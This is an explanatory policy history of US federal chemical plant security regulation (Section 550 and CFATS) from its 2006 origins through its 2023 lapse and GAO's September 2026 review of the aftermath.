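Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state rules on the same subject. The ACC had supported chemical security laws in Maryland and New York, but it wanted a single national programme to replace what Durbin called a "patchwork of potentially conflicting state efforts". Without one, a company with plants in ten states might need ten different kinds of security plan.

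New Jersey had the most to lose from preemption. Lautenberg told his colleagues that an attack on one chemical plant in Kearny could endanger 12 million people. The state had also regulated the industry before the federal government did, passing the Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act after the Bhopal leak. Lautenberg said the act became the model for the federal accident rules.

In November 2005 New Jersey ordered about 140 chemical sites to assess their weaknesses and follow a set of security practices. The state had already accepted the ACC's code as a "best practice", but sites under the Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act also had to review whether they could use safer technology. They did not have to adopt it, but the compulsory review still went beyond federal law.

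An amendment from Voinovich might have put such an order at risk. It would have overridden any state rule that was an obstacle to carrying out the federal law or that frustrated an overwhelming need for uniformity. The committee rejected it 9 to 7, with three Republicans voting against it. The committee's bill would have left stricter state rules in force unless they actually conflicted with the federal law. New Jersey's review would probably have remained in force, since a company could study safer processes and still meet a federal security standard.

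### Why Congress acted in 2006

Terrorists had not attacked an American chemical plant before the law passed, though there had been plots, including one in 1998–99 against a site near Sacramento that held millions of gallons of propane. One of the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, a chemical engineer, had ordered ingredients on his employer's stationery. But the senators relied mainly on the attacks of September 2001, when terrorists used ordinary airliners as weapons, and on evidence that chemical sites were easy to enter. In 2004 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported on a journalist who had easily walked into 60 plants in four cities.

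The administration had gradually given up on voluntary security. In July 2002 Tom Ridge, Bush's homeland security adviser, said it had been leaning towards a voluntary approach. By October he and Whitman were calling for a law, and the White House recommended one in a February 2003 strategy. In June 2005 Robert Stephan of the Department of Homeland Security told Collins's committee that companies' voluntary efforts would not "sufficiently address security for the entire chemical sector".

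These statements mattered because they came from an administration that had hoped to avoid legislation. But they cannot fully explain why Congress acted, since the law passed nearly four years after Ridge called for one. The administration also did not send Congress a detailed bill of its own. Even in June 2005, Stephan could offer principles but few specifics.

The ACC's position changed over the same period. In 2002 it tried to change a bill that would have put the EPA in charge. Jack Gerard wrote in Industry Today's *Pillars Of Security* (2016) that the ACC had "led the charge" for legislation since February 2003, the month of the White House strategy. By 2005 it was asking for a law that the Department of Homeland Security would enforce, with flexible standards, credit for the ACC's own code and no power for officials to dictate processes. State laws gave it another reason to want federal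 action.

The industry was not entirely united, but by then its resistance to a law was limited. Trade associations for smaller chemical makers and for oil refiners told Collins's committee that they did not oppose one. Companies also had some experience with binding security rules at ports. Between July 2004 and July 2005, the Coast Guard had shut down 32 port facilities, three of them chemical sites. Several industry witnesses nevertheless praised the port rules as a model for the new law.

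Despite agreement that a law was needed, Congress still had no bill that could pass. In March 2006, at an event the ACC co-sponsored, Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff called for legislation by the end of the year. He asked Congress again on 8 September, according to CISA. With Inhofe's hold on the Senate bill and a second committee still considering the House bill, congressional negotiators put a short provision into the department's annual spending bill.

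Congress had to fund the department, so the spending bill was much harder to block than a separate bill. The negotiators could also combine parts of the House and Senate bills and leave out whatever they could not agree on. President Bush signed the spending bill on 4 October 2006.

### What Section 550 said

Section 550, only a few paragraphs long, gave the department six months to issue rules for chemical sites that it judged to present "high levels of security risk". Those sites had to assess their vulnerabilities and carry out security plans that met risk-based performance standards. The department had to review each assessment and plan, and it could inspect sites, fine them and close those that still failed to comply. Only the department could sue a company to enforce the law.

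Congress also barred the department from rejecting a plan because a particular security measure was present or absent, though the department could reject a plan that failed to meet the performance standards. This rule closely followed an amendment by Voinovich that Collins's committee had accepted. Under it, the department could not require safer technology or a specific fence or camera. A company could still use safer technology as one way to meet the standards.

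| | Collins-Lieberman bill, as approved in committee | Section 550 |
|---|---|---|
| Safer technology | An option for companies; department could not require it | Not mentioned; department could not require any particular measure |
| Industry programmes | Acceptable if they met every requirement | Acceptable if they met the law's requirements |
| Stricter state rules | Allowed unless they actually conflicted | Not mentioned |
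| Chemical sites in ports | Covered | Exempt if under the port security law |
| Drinking water and sewage works | Covered | Exempt |
| Civil penalty | Up to $50,000 a day | Up to $25,000 a day |
| Prison for wilful violations | Up to two years | None |
| Expiry | None | Three years |

The department could approve an industry's own security programme if it met the law's requirements, which gave ACC members a way to get the credit they wanted. The ACC later said in *The Race for Chemical Security* (2008) that the law "reflected many of ACC's views". This seems fair, since Section 550 met most of the requests Durbin had made in 2005, though it did not expressly prevent states from setting stricter rules. In December 2007 Congress expressly allowed stricter state rules unless they actually conflicted with the federal law.

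Section 550 also exempted sites that the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy owned or operated, and those that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulated. These sites had their own security arrangements, as did the roughly 300 chemical sites under the port security law, where the Coast Guard reviewed plans and could stop operations.

The exemption for water was harder to defend on security grounds. A 2002 law made larger drinking water systems assess their vulnerabilities but did not require them to install any protection. Sewage works had no comparable federal security rules. Both kinds of site could hold large amounts of chlorine, and they included many of the places where switching to safer chemicals was most practical. But leaving them out removed the concern behind Inhofe's hold.

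The department's authority would end in October 2009, three years after the law took effect, unless Congress renewed or replaced it first. The short term suited a stopgap measure that had bypassed the usual committees. Congress then extended the deadline without passing a permanent law. As of December 2010, the authority was due to expire in March 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service. Because each extension was temporary, the rules could lapse without a vote to repeal them.

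## How the federal chemical security rules worked, 2007 to 2023

Section 550 let the Department of Homeland Security write its chemical security rules without the usual public consultation. According to CISA, the department asked for comments anyway. It announced the finished rule on 2 April 2007, two days before its six-month deadline, in *DHS Releases Comprehensive Regulations for Securing High Risk Chemical Facilities* (2007). The department then took more than five years to approve the first security plan.

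### One site's path through the rules

Suppose a swimming pool supplier kept forty 150-pound cylinders of chlorine in a warehouse in 2008. The owner first had to check the department's list of 322 chemicals, each with at least one threshold quantity. The threshold was 10,000 pounds for butane, a fuel, but only 15 pounds for oxygen difluoride, which a thief could use as a weapon. The department's draft would have made companies report "any amount" of several chemicals, but it set thresholds for these after industry, other agencies and members of Congress commented, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*. The warehouse's 6,000 pounds of chlorine exceeded both thresholds for that chemical, 2,500 pounds for the risk of a release and 500 pounds for the risk of theft.

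The owner had 60 days to fill in an online questionnaire, called the Top-Screen, about the site's location and chemicals. The department used the answers to estimate the harm an attack could do. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) describes the three models it used. For a release, the department assumed that attackers would let the chemical out on the site, and estimated the risk to people nearby. For theft, it assumed that they would take the chemical and use it wherever it would do the most harm. For sabotage, it assumed that they would mix the chemical with water elsewhere to cause a toxic release in a medium-sized city. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015), about 80 per cent of sites had nothing more to do after this stage because the department did not consider them high-risk.

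Suppose the department provisionally put the warehouse in Tier 4, the lowest of the four high-risk tiers, because of the danger of theft. The owner then had to assess the site's weaknesses. After reading the assessment, the department confirmed or changed the tier, and the owner wrote a security plan. The plan had to meet whichever of these 18 performance standards applied to the site:

| Subject | Standards |
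|---|---|
| Keeping intruders out | Guarding the perimeter; protecting critical equipment and stores; controlling access; deterring, detecting and delaying attackers |
| Controlling the chemicals | Safe shipping, receipt and storage; preventing theft and diversion; preventing sabotage |
| Computers | Cybersecurity |
| People | Background checks; training; naming the staff responsible for security |
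| Threats and emergencies | Response plans; extra measures when the national threat level rises; measures against specific threats |
| Upkeep and records | Maintaining security equipment; reporting serious incidents; investigating them; keeping records |

The department expected more of sites in higher tiers. Its cybersecurity guidance, for example, covered subjects such as access to systems, staff training and disaster recovery, and set different expectations for each tier.

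Suppose the warehouse plan relied on a locked cage. A reviewer could object that nobody would notice a thief cutting through it at night, but could not insist on an alarm, because Congress had barred the department from requiring any particular measure. The blog Chemical Facility Security News (2011) complained that officials could only explain what was wrong and hope that the company would find a suitable remedy. Inspectors later worked around this by telling managers what the department had approved at similar sites. The department and the company negotiated the plan over several drafts, as Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Security Model* (2016) describes.

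Once the plan looked adequate, the department authorised it and sent inspectors to check that it matched the site. If it did, the department approved the plan, and its measures became binding on the company. Inspectors returned from time to time. If they found a promised alarm missing, the department could order the company to install it. If the company disobeyed, the department could fine it up to $25,000 a day, close the site, or both. The company could leave the programme by keeping less than 500 pounds of chlorine.

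### How CFATS differed from the industry's code

CFATS was structured much like the ACC's Security Code. Both had four tiers and required companies to assess their weaknesses and then choose their own improvements. Under Section 550, a company could also submit an industry programme instead of a standard plan. The main differences were who had to take part and who checked the work.

| | Security Code of 2002 | CFATS |
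|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | ACC members | Any high-risk site that the law did not exempt |
| Who ranked the sites | The company | The department |
| Who decided whether the improvements were enough | The company | The department |
| Outside checks | One, to confirm that the company had installed its physical improvements | One before approval, then repeated inspections |
| Penalty | Possible loss of membership | Fines or closure |

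The wider coverage brought in universities, laboratories and "even a few prisons", according to the programme's acting director, Graydon, in *Building a Strong Foundation for Chemical Security Regulations*.

### The leaked memorandum and the backlog

In July 2011 a new director and deputy director took over the division that ran CFATS, and their superior asked them to review it. They submitted their findings in a confidential memorandum in November. Fox News published it on 22 December, according to Security Magazine's *Measuring Industry Progress After CFATS*. The division had not approved any security plans or inspected any sites for compliance.

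*Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Caldwell 2012), testimony by a GAO director, summarises the memorandum. The division's director blamed poor planning, weak internal controls and staff who lacked the necessary skills. She also complained that the division relied too much on contractors and had too little control over official vehicles, purchase cards and travel. Her superior told Congress that the memorandum was not a formal audit and that it left out progress the division had made with companies. This was a fair caution about the director's opinions, but the lack of approved plans was documented. By December 2012 the division had approved only 18, all with conditions. The department had set aside about $442 million for CFATS between the 2007 and 2012 fiscal years.

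Part of the delay came from how the division reviewed the plans. It had not told its reviewers how to judge them, so they treated the 18 performance standards as a checklist of specific requirements, contrary to the intent of the law. The division then tried judging whether a site's defences worked as a whole. But specialists in different subjects read each plan one after another, and a single quality reviewer then had to check thousands of plans. Companies had also submitted plans of uneven quality.

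In July 2012 the division began having team members read different parts of a plan at the same time. It returned faulty plans as soon as someone found a problem, instead of finishing the review first. It also stopped waiting for perfect paperwork before sending inspectors. Officials called the new process a "quantum leap", but they had no data on how long the old one took, so GAO could not measure the improvement.

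In April 2013, GAO estimated that the division would need another seven to nine years to get through the roughly 3,120 plans it had yet to start on, because it expected to approve 30 to 40 a month. Two years later, GAO found that the division could finish the remaining 900 or so plans in 9 to 12 months. Officials attributed the faster pace to more efficient reviews, better guidance and a new case management system. Chemical Facility Security News adds that inspectors had gained experience and moved on to lower-risk sites. By February 2019, the department had cleared the backlog, according to GAO.

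| Date | Sites screened so far | Sites rated high-risk | Plans approved so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | about 40,000 | about 4,500 | 0 |
| January 2013 | about 40,000 | about 4,400 | 18 (December 2012) |
| February 2014 | | | 506 |
| April 2015 | about 37,000 | about 2,900 | about 2,000 |
| May 2018 | just over 40,000 | about 3,500 | 2,466 |
| December 2019 | | about 3,300 | |
| 2023 | | about 3,200 | |

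The 2014 figure comes from the Congressional Research Service and the others from GAO, whose counts of screened sites differ slightly. The number of approvals for 2015 is the number of high-risk sites minus the plans still awaiting approval. Sites had submitted 88 per cent of the screening questionnaires by the end of 2009, so the department had identified most of the high-risk sites years before it approved their security plans.

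### Errors in the risk formula

The tiers determined how much security a site needed, so mistakes in the ranking could leave a dangerous site with weak protection or none. The department's rule called for ranking sites by how much harm an attack could do, how likely someone was to attempt one, and how likely the attempt was to succeed. In 2013 GAO found that the department was mostly measuring harm, and only in deaths and injuries, leaving out economic damage.

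About 90 per cent of ranked sites were in the programme because of the risk of theft, and for these the department did not consider how likely an attempt was. Officials said they could not predict where a thief would use a chemical. GAO pointed out that the sabotage model included a threat estimate even though it also assumed an attack at an unknown place. For sabotage and release, the department was using threat data that were five years old, which officials said they had not realised.

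The department also treated every site as equally easy to attack. It asked companies detailed questions about their defences but ignored the answers when it assigned tiers, because it had not checked them and thought companies tended to overstate or understate their weaknesses. Leaving defences out meant that the tiers did not measure the whole risk, but it had some merit. Under the ACC's code, good security could cancel out a much larger population at risk, and a site that earned a lower tier through good security might then have less reason to keep its guards.

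Some mistakes were simpler. In 2011 the department found that it had fed wrong data into the release model, so it moved about 250 sites to lower tiers and later dropped about 100 of them from the programme. In 2012 it discovered that the model had left out population density for about 150 sites in places such as Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico, but officials expected this to hardly affect the tiers.

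Companies made mistakes too. Until 2016, a site with toxic chemicals had to calculate how far a dangerous cloud could spread. GAO repeated the calculation for a random sample and estimated in 2015 that more than 2,700 of about 6,400 such sites had reported the wrong distance. That figure was near the bottom of the likely range, and GAO's central estimate was 4,173. One site with more than 200,000 pounds of ammonia had reported 0.9 miles when the correct distance was 2.4 miles. A circle with the larger radius covers about seven times the area, so the department could have badly underestimated the number of people at risk.

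The department spent three years rebuilding the formula with outside experts. In October 2016 it introduced a new questionnaire for companies, and it began calculating the distances itself and checking most submissions by hand. By February 2018 it had assessed 29,195 sites and rated 3,500 of them high-risk, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018). Of these, 889 had been through the old system without receiving a tier, 265 were new to the programme, and 1,345 changed tiers. The remaining 1,000 or so, fewer than a third, kept their existing tier. The department also released 430 sites it had previously ranked.

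Some of these changes happened because companies had changed their chemical stocks, but the department also attributed many to better estimates of the harm from stolen chemicals and of where people lived around a site. So for up to nine years, the department had probably left hundreds of high-risk sites outside the rules and made others follow them unnecessarily.

### The explosion in West, Texas

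On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) is dedicated to those who died.

The depot had never sent the department a questionnaire, so CFATS officials were not monitoring it. They relied on companies to report themselves. Carrier Management (2013) quoted a person familiar with the programme as saying it had few field auditors and a small budget for spot inspections. A company that had never heard of CFATS, or preferred to ignore it, could easily escape notice.

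Registration might not have prevented the disaster. Chemical Facility Security News (2013) argued that the disaster looked like an industrial accident, and that CFATS inspectors had no power over safety. Inspectors who saw something dangerous could mention it to the owner, but confidentiality rules probably barred them from telling the workplace safety regulator. But in 2016 the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives concluded that someone had set the fire deliberately, though it announced no arrest. If the bureau was right, better security might have helped.

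President Obama ordered federal agencies to share more information about chemical sites. The department compared its records with the EPA's and wrote to about 3,300 sites that seemed not to have reported. Nearly half had already reported, and others were exempt, had closed or held too little of any listed chemical. But 1,056 had to file a questionnaire. As of April 2015, the department had rated 24 of these high-risk and was still deciding on 44. This suggests that relatively few of the most dangerous sites had failed to report. The comparison could not reveal sites missing from both agencies' records, though, and the department was still checking lists from the states.

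Emergency crews also still lacked information. GAO estimated in 2018 that about 32 per cent of high-risk sites held at least one chemical that companies might not have to report to local emergency planners. One was aluminium powder, which gives off flammable gas if firefighters spray it with water. The department had put the missing details on a secure website, but only 14 local accounts had access. Officials from 13 of the 15 planning committees that GAO interviewed said they could not see the information.

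### The 2014 act and its quicker route

In November 2013 Congress was still extending CFATS for short periods, and the programme's authority ran only until 15 January 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service. This made investment risky for companies, since a new law might require something different. In December 2014 Congress replaced Section 550 with an act that authorised the programme for four years and required the department to set up a way for employees and contractors to report violations.

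The act created a faster route to approval for sites in Tiers 3 and 4. Instead of designing its own plan, a company could adopt a list of specific security measures that the department published. This brought back, as an option, the kind of detailed instructions that Congress had in 2006 barred the department from imposing. Few sites had used the route by 2017, though small companies without security experts might have been expected to welcome it. One possible reason is that it opened in June 2015, after the department had approved most companies' ordinary plans.

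### Whether performance standards suited a changing threat

Chemical Facility Security News presented CFATS as a model for regulating cybersecurity. If regulators name the software or equipment that companies must use, attackers may have changed their methods by the time the rule takes effect. A rule that describes the required result can stay the same while companies change their defences. According to the blog, CFATS had shown that such rules could work and still be enforceable, because each approved plan turned a broad standard into specific commitments.

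It also argued that the approach needed clear standards, cooperation on both sides, time to negotiate and many inspectors. The regulator had to limit the number of sites it covered to keep the work manageable. The early backlog supports this view, since the department began with thousands of plans and too few people able to judge them.

Flexible standards can also make inspections less predictable. Three of the 11 trade associations that GAO interviewed in 2018 said that inspectors applied the standards inconsistently. Officials replied that different sites needed different measures. Fencing a whole campus, for example, might waste money if the company could put barriers around the few buildings that held dangerous chemicals. Both explanations could be true, and an outsider would find it hard to tell an inconsistent inspection from one that reflected real differences between sites. But seven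 of the associations said that inspections had improved since the programme began.

The department did not fully use the flexibility it had. GAO reported in 2020 that the department had not updated its guidance on meeting the standards, including the cybersecurity standard, in more than ten years. The list of chemicals was harder to change because that required a new regulation. In 2014 the department asked for ideas on revising the rules, but by July 2018 it had not proposed any changes and was still using the list it had published in 2007.

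### Overlap with other rules

Some companies had to comply with both CFATS and another federal regulator's rules. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021) compared CFATS with eight other programmes for chemical safety or security, run by four departments or agencies. Each programme had rules or advice that broadly matched at least half of the 18 CFATS standards. At least 550 of the 3,300 CFATS sites also came under one or more of these programmes.

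CFATS let companies avoid some duplicate work by reusing material they had prepared for another agency, but the department did not explain in its guidance which material would count. The agencies had also not worked out which sites they had in common, so they could not tell how much work was being duplicated.

GAO found gaps as well as overlaps. More than 1,600 drinking water and sewage facilities were exempt from CFATS, and the other programmes that applied to them had no equivalent for four of the CFATS standards. The Department of Homeland Security said that in most cases nobody required these facilities to have security in proportion to their risk. GAO recommended that the department and the EPA study the gap together, but the EPA disagreed.

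### How much safer the sites became

Officials often called CFATS a success, and Graydon described its standards as "the cornerstone of America's chemical security culture". The inspections provide some support for this. When inspectors began returning to sites with approved plans, they found that 34 of the first 69 had missed a deadline for at least one promised improvement. A company that had made no commitment to the government might have put the improvements off for longer. GAO's *Chemical Security* reported in September 2026 that, according to CISA officials, inspectors had also found unmonitored intrusion alarms and staff without complete background checks.

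The department carried out 50 of these compliance inspections in the 2014 fiscal year and 1,571 in 2017. Of the 3,553 it had completed by May 2018, only two led to an order to correct a violation. At one of the two sites, inspectors found neither the chain-link fence nor the gate alarm that the company had described in its plan. Both companies fixed the problems. The department also issued five other orders, mostly for failing to submit an acceptable plan, with fines totaling $38,691.88, less than the maximum fine for a single site over two days.

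Officials said they issued few orders because they helped companies comply before punishing them. They telephoned companies before inspections and visited sites to give advice. This explanation seems plausible, since the threat of closure can influence a company even if the department never carries it out. But a regulator reluctant to find fault would also issue very few orders, so the low number is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

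The clearest physical change was that many companies got rid of dangerous chemicals. Officials told GAO in 2012 that more than 1,600 sites had removed listed chemicals altogether after the department asked for a vulnerability assessment. Others reduced their stocks below the threshold. Congress had refused to make companies adopt safer technology, but removing or reducing the chemicals spared them the cost of a security plan. The number of sites may overstate the fall in total risk if companies moved stocks elsewhere or arranged more frequent deliveries.

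Such decisions account for only part of the fall from more than 7,000 sites that first seemed high-risk to 2,984 in August 2016, although Chemical Facility Security News credits them for it. The department had also removed sites after correcting its formula, and the later re-ranking raised the number again.

Nobody measured how much harder the remaining sites were to attack. In 2016 the department began developing a score for each site's security plan, based on how well the site could detect and delay intruders, respond to them, protect its computers and manage its security. The department planned to compare a company's first plan with the approved version. GAO objected that this would show which measures a company had added, but not how much they had reduced its vulnerability. Officials replied that they could not easily determine how vulnerable a site had been before it joined. GAO suggested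 using the company's first plan and assessment as the starting point, and the department agreed to work on it.

Even a good before-and-after score would not have shown what companies would have done without the law. The ACC said in Thomasnet's *DHS Regulations Ensure Chemical Facility Security* that its members had already spent over $3.5 billion on security by the spring of 2007, so some of the fences that federal inspectors later approved predated the inspectors' authority. CFATS probably made more difference at sites outside the industry's own programmes, but GAO's figures do not separate those sites from the rest.

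Counting attacks would not settle the question either, because there had been none before the rules. Researchers may now find it difficult to produce better evidence, because when GAO asked for the programme's old data for its 2026 report, CISA no longer kept them in a form that GAO could readily review.

### The break-in of January 2024

CFATS had required companies to submit detailed descriptions of their own weaknesses to the government through one online system. In January 2024, six months after the programme expired, hackers broke into that system through a remote-access device made by the software company Ivanti. CISA told companies in June that the intruders might have seen their questionnaires, vulnerability assessments and security plans, as well as personal details submitted so the government could check people for terrorist links. It said it had encrypted the data and had found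 no evidence that anyone had copied them.

The Security Code had not created the same danger, because companies kept their assessments to themselves. A regulator needs to know a site's weaknesses to judge whether it is secure, and CFATS had gathered that information for thousands of sites in one place.

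## What happened when the chemical rules expired in 2023

Congress never made CFATS permanent. The 2006 law had an end date because it was a stopgap, and each extension set a new one. Congress passed the last extension in July 2020, according to Bulk Transporter, and it expired at the end of 27 July 2023.

### How one senator stopped the renewal

Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, introduced a House bill on 6 July 2023 to extend the programme for two years. The House passed it on 25 July by 409 votes to 1. The lone opponent was Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, according to HSToday. The Senate then had two days left to act before the programme expired. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, accused its Republican leaders of starting too late, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*.

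The Senate was busy with the annual defence bill and about to leave for its August break. On 26 July Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once if no senator objects. Rand Paul of Kentucky, the committee's senior Republican, objected.

The bill's supporters could still have sought an ordinary debate and vote, but that can take days, and they had only one day. In 2006, negotiators had got around a hold by using a spending bill, but supporters had none available this time because the government's financial year does not end until 30 September. Chemical Facility Security News (2023) pointed out that the House bill would have recreated this problem. The House committee had changed the bill's end date from 30 September 2025 to 27 July that year.

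Paul's speech appears in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023). He said he favoured standards against terrorism, but argued that companies had protected their plants before 2001 because they had money invested in them and their insurers demanded fences. He thought the federal rules kept out small competitors that could not afford the compliance costs. He also complained that the committee had held no hearings since the last renewal on whether CFATS worked, and said GAO had found that much of CFATS duplicated other programmes.

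Paul offered to allow the extension if the Senate added his Duplication Scoring Act, which would have required every new bill to be checked for overlap with existing programmes. Peters's committee had approved that act earlier in the year, but Peters refused to add it because it had nothing to do with chemicals and other committees had concerns about it. Paul then blocked the extension, and the Senate left without voting on it.

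Paul had a point about the lack of hearings, since the department had never shown how much CFATS reduced sites' vulnerability. But he overstated the duplication. In 2021, GAO had found overlapping rules at about one site in six, and the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) noted that GAO had found gaps too. He also left the harm to neighbours out of his argument about self-interest.

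The evidence on small companies is mixed. Eric Byer, head of the chemical distributors' association, said that 98 per cent of its members were small businesses and that the association wanted CFATS back, according to 3E, which publishes news on chemical regulation. But these members had already paid to comply, so their support does not show whether the cost had kept other companies out of the business.

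### What stopped on 28 July

According to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, from that Friday the agency could no longer make companies report their chemicals, admit inspectors or carry out their security plans. The agency cancelled upcoming inspections and told inspectors not to process reports or deal with emails about CFATS. Companies could also no longer check employees against the government's terrorist watchlist.

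Paul told Bloomberg Government that "nobody will notice". He said companies had had 20 years to strengthen their sites and would not tear down their fences. The Congressional Research Service agreed that companies might keep their equipment, but pointed out that they also needed trained staff to watch monitors and respond to alarms. A company could now stop paying for those staff without breaking any federal chemical security rule.

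Four months later, in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (2023), Kelly Murray, who ran chemical security at CISA, estimated the effects of the lapse. The agency had been doing about 160 inspections a month and had found security gaps in more than a third of them. At that rate, inspectors would have found gaps at more than 200 sites since July. Murray also estimated that at least 200 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals that needed better protection. CISA could not identify these sites because they no longer had to report to it.

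An official campaigning to bring the programme back made these projections from its past results. They are a reasonable guide to how many checks CISA missed, but not to how many sites became less secure, since some companies presumably found and fixed problems themselves. The lapse also halted work on a proposal to tighten the physical and cybersecurity standards.

### ChemLock, the voluntary replacement

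CISA moved its roughly 100 inspectors to ChemLock, a free advisory programme it had started in November 2021. Any site with dangerous chemicals could ask for a visit, staff training, or an exercise in which managers talked through an imaginary attack. In *Making ChemLock Safety Act Compliant*, Patrick Coyle, who also writes Chemical Facility Security News, lists the questions that CISA asked companies through ChemLock. They covered whether a company could detect an attack, delay the attackers and respond in time, whether its computers were protected, and whether it had the procedures to carry out its plan. Coyle recognised these as a condensed version of the 18 CFATS standards.

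ChemLock could reach companies that CFATS had not covered. Coyle says in *Chemical Security Inspector Reduction in Force* that CISA's regional offices sent inspectors to some of the smaller ones after the lapse. Many of these companies had probably never had expert advice on security. But companies did not have to ask for advice or follow it. Murray called ChemLock "in no way a replacement for CFATS".

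In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed phasing out ChemLock as well. Its 2026 budget request would have ended chemical inspectors' work and cut 224 positions, saving $40 million, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025). Staff left before Congress decided, many of them under programs that kept paying them for a time after they agreed to resign.

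GAO counted 214 active CISA staff dedicated to chemical security at the end of September 2024 and 52 a year later. The biggest fall, from 143 to 24, was in the division that employed the inspectors. Authorised positions fell only from 224 to 207 over the same year. The count of 52 excludes people on leave who were about to resign. It also predates layoffs in October 2025 that may have affected the chemical security office, according to Government Executive's *Multiple CISA divisions targeted in shutdown layoffs, people familiar say* (2025).

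ChemLock continued on a much smaller scale. By 2026 CISA had stopped most on-site assessments but still offered some training and guidance. In February 2025 the agency finished drafting an assessment of risks to the chemical sector, the first since 2015, but put it on hold while the administration reviewed the policy behind it.

### GAO's review of September 2026

GAO spent 19 months examining what CISA had done since the lapse and published its findings on 8 September 2026. It studied CISA's staffing records and documents, interviewed CISA officials, and visited five chemical sites. It also spoke to three trade associations, six companies and an industry council that works with the government on security.

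GAO acknowledged that these interviews could not represent the whole industry. It chose the six companies partly because CISA recommended them, they were near GAO staff or they sat on the industry council, and all six had agreed to talk. The three trade associations, including the ACC, had publicly supported renewing CFATS in 2023. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what supporters missed about the program than of how its expiration affected the average site.

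Several companies said they no longer knew whom to call at CISA. One described an incident before the staff cuts, when an illegal campfire spread to its perimeter fence. Its CISA contact brought together the police, the fire department, social services and the railway company that owned the land next door. The company said it would not have known how to arrange this itself.

Everyone GAO interviewed in industry, along with CISA officials, said the most serious loss was the Personnel Surety Program, which checked people with access to sensitive parts of a site against the terrorist watchlist. Companies can look into an applicant's credit history themselves, but they need the government to search the watchlist.

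CISA had started the checks in December 2015 at the highest-risk sites and extended them to all CFATS sites in July 2019. A company could send names to CISA, use another of the department's vetting programmes, or inspect a card that the government had issued after a similar check. CISA considered inspecting cards by eye less secure, since a guard might miss a forged or cancelled one.

### What 13 matches are worth

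The department told GAO that it had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, or roughly one in 38,000. CISA officials, however, described the 500,000 as the number of people they were checking continuously when the programme ended. Because people joined and left all the time, the total vetted over the years should have been higher, and the true match rate may have been lower.

In November 2023 Murray argued that CISA would probably have identified a known or suspected terrorist in the four months since the lapse. The claim was plausible but less certain than it sounded. At 9,000 names a month, companies had hired or admitted about 36,000 people without a check. If matches occur at random, at a rate of one per 38,000 names, the chance of at least one among those people is about 60 per cent. But there were only 13 matches in just over seven and a half years, and at that rate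 the chance of at least one in any four months is a little over 40 per cent.

The checks cost CISA about $500,000 a year for about eight years, or about $4 million in total. That works out to roughly $300,000 per match and $8 per person vetted. The total is a tenth of what the administration hoped to save in one year by cutting chemical security.

The cost per match doesn't measure the cost of preventing an attack, because the watchlist includes people whom the government has linked to terrorism in some way but who may have no plan to harm anyone. GAO did not report what happened to the 13 or whether any of them lost access to a site. The figure leaves out what companies spent on collecting names and what the government spends on the watchlist. It also leaves out the benefit of deterring anyone who stayed away from chemical plants because of the checks.

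A better test is how much the checks would have to reduce the risk of an attack to be worth their $4 million cost. If an attack by an insider would do $1 billion of damage, the checks would have to lower the chance of one over the eight years by 0.4 percentage points. Nobody knows whether they did, but the reduction needed is small.

### The department's refusal

GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to have their staff vetted voluntarily, and ask Congress for new powers if necessary. CISA officials had told GAO that they had no explicit authority to restart the old programme, but they had not formally assessed whether the agency's general duty to support the sector would allow a voluntary one. They also worried that far more sites might want to take part than the roughly 3,200 CFATS had covered. GAO answered that CISA could limit the programme's size, and that existing federal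 vetting schemes might meet some of the need. GAO did not propose restoring CFATS itself, which only Congress can do.

The Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation in a letter dated 24 August 2026. It said that collecting sensitive personal information voluntarily would raise legal, privacy and resource problems, and that people would need a way to challenge mistakes. It also said CISA was already helping companies with staff security through services such as ChemLock. The department asked GAO to treat the recommendation as "closed as implemented", but GAO declined to drop it.

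The privacy concern is serious. The hackers who broke into CISA's system in January 2024 may have seen personal details that companies had submitted for these checks. A wrongly flagged worker could also lose a job. But the department had managed similar problems for about eight years, and these concerns are better reasons to design a programme carefully than to go without one. The department's point about ChemLock is much weaker. ChemLock advises companies on insider threats but does not let them search the watchlist, and CISA had already cut most of its services.

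### What nobody measured

On the day the rules lapsed, Mark Green, chairman of the House homeland security committee, said he had asked GAO to study what ending CFATS would do. "I guess we'll find out this way," he told Bloomberg Government. In June 2026, CISA told GAO that it had not assessed how the lapse affected security at chemical sites.

No agency has compared how hard sites were to attack before and after July 2023. A comparison would now be difficult because CISA can no longer inspect sites, and GAO judged CISA's old inspection records too unreliable to use.

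Citing a study by the department, Murray said in January 2024 that CFATS had raised security at chemical sites by 60 per cent. 3E, which reported the figure, did not explain how the study measured security. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not show how much of that gain sites kept after the rules expired. Neither Paul's prediction that nothing would change nor his opponents' warnings have been tested.

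### Attempts to bring the rules back

In August 2023, Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) predicted that Congress would renew the programme by September because many members supported it. In January 2024, a White House official called renewal one of the administration's "highest legislative priorities". Peters still wanted renewal, as did two Republican senators, Shelley Moore Capito and James Lankford. Byer told 3E that Lee later tried to add it to the annual defence bill with help from the distributors' association, but none of these efforts restored the rules.

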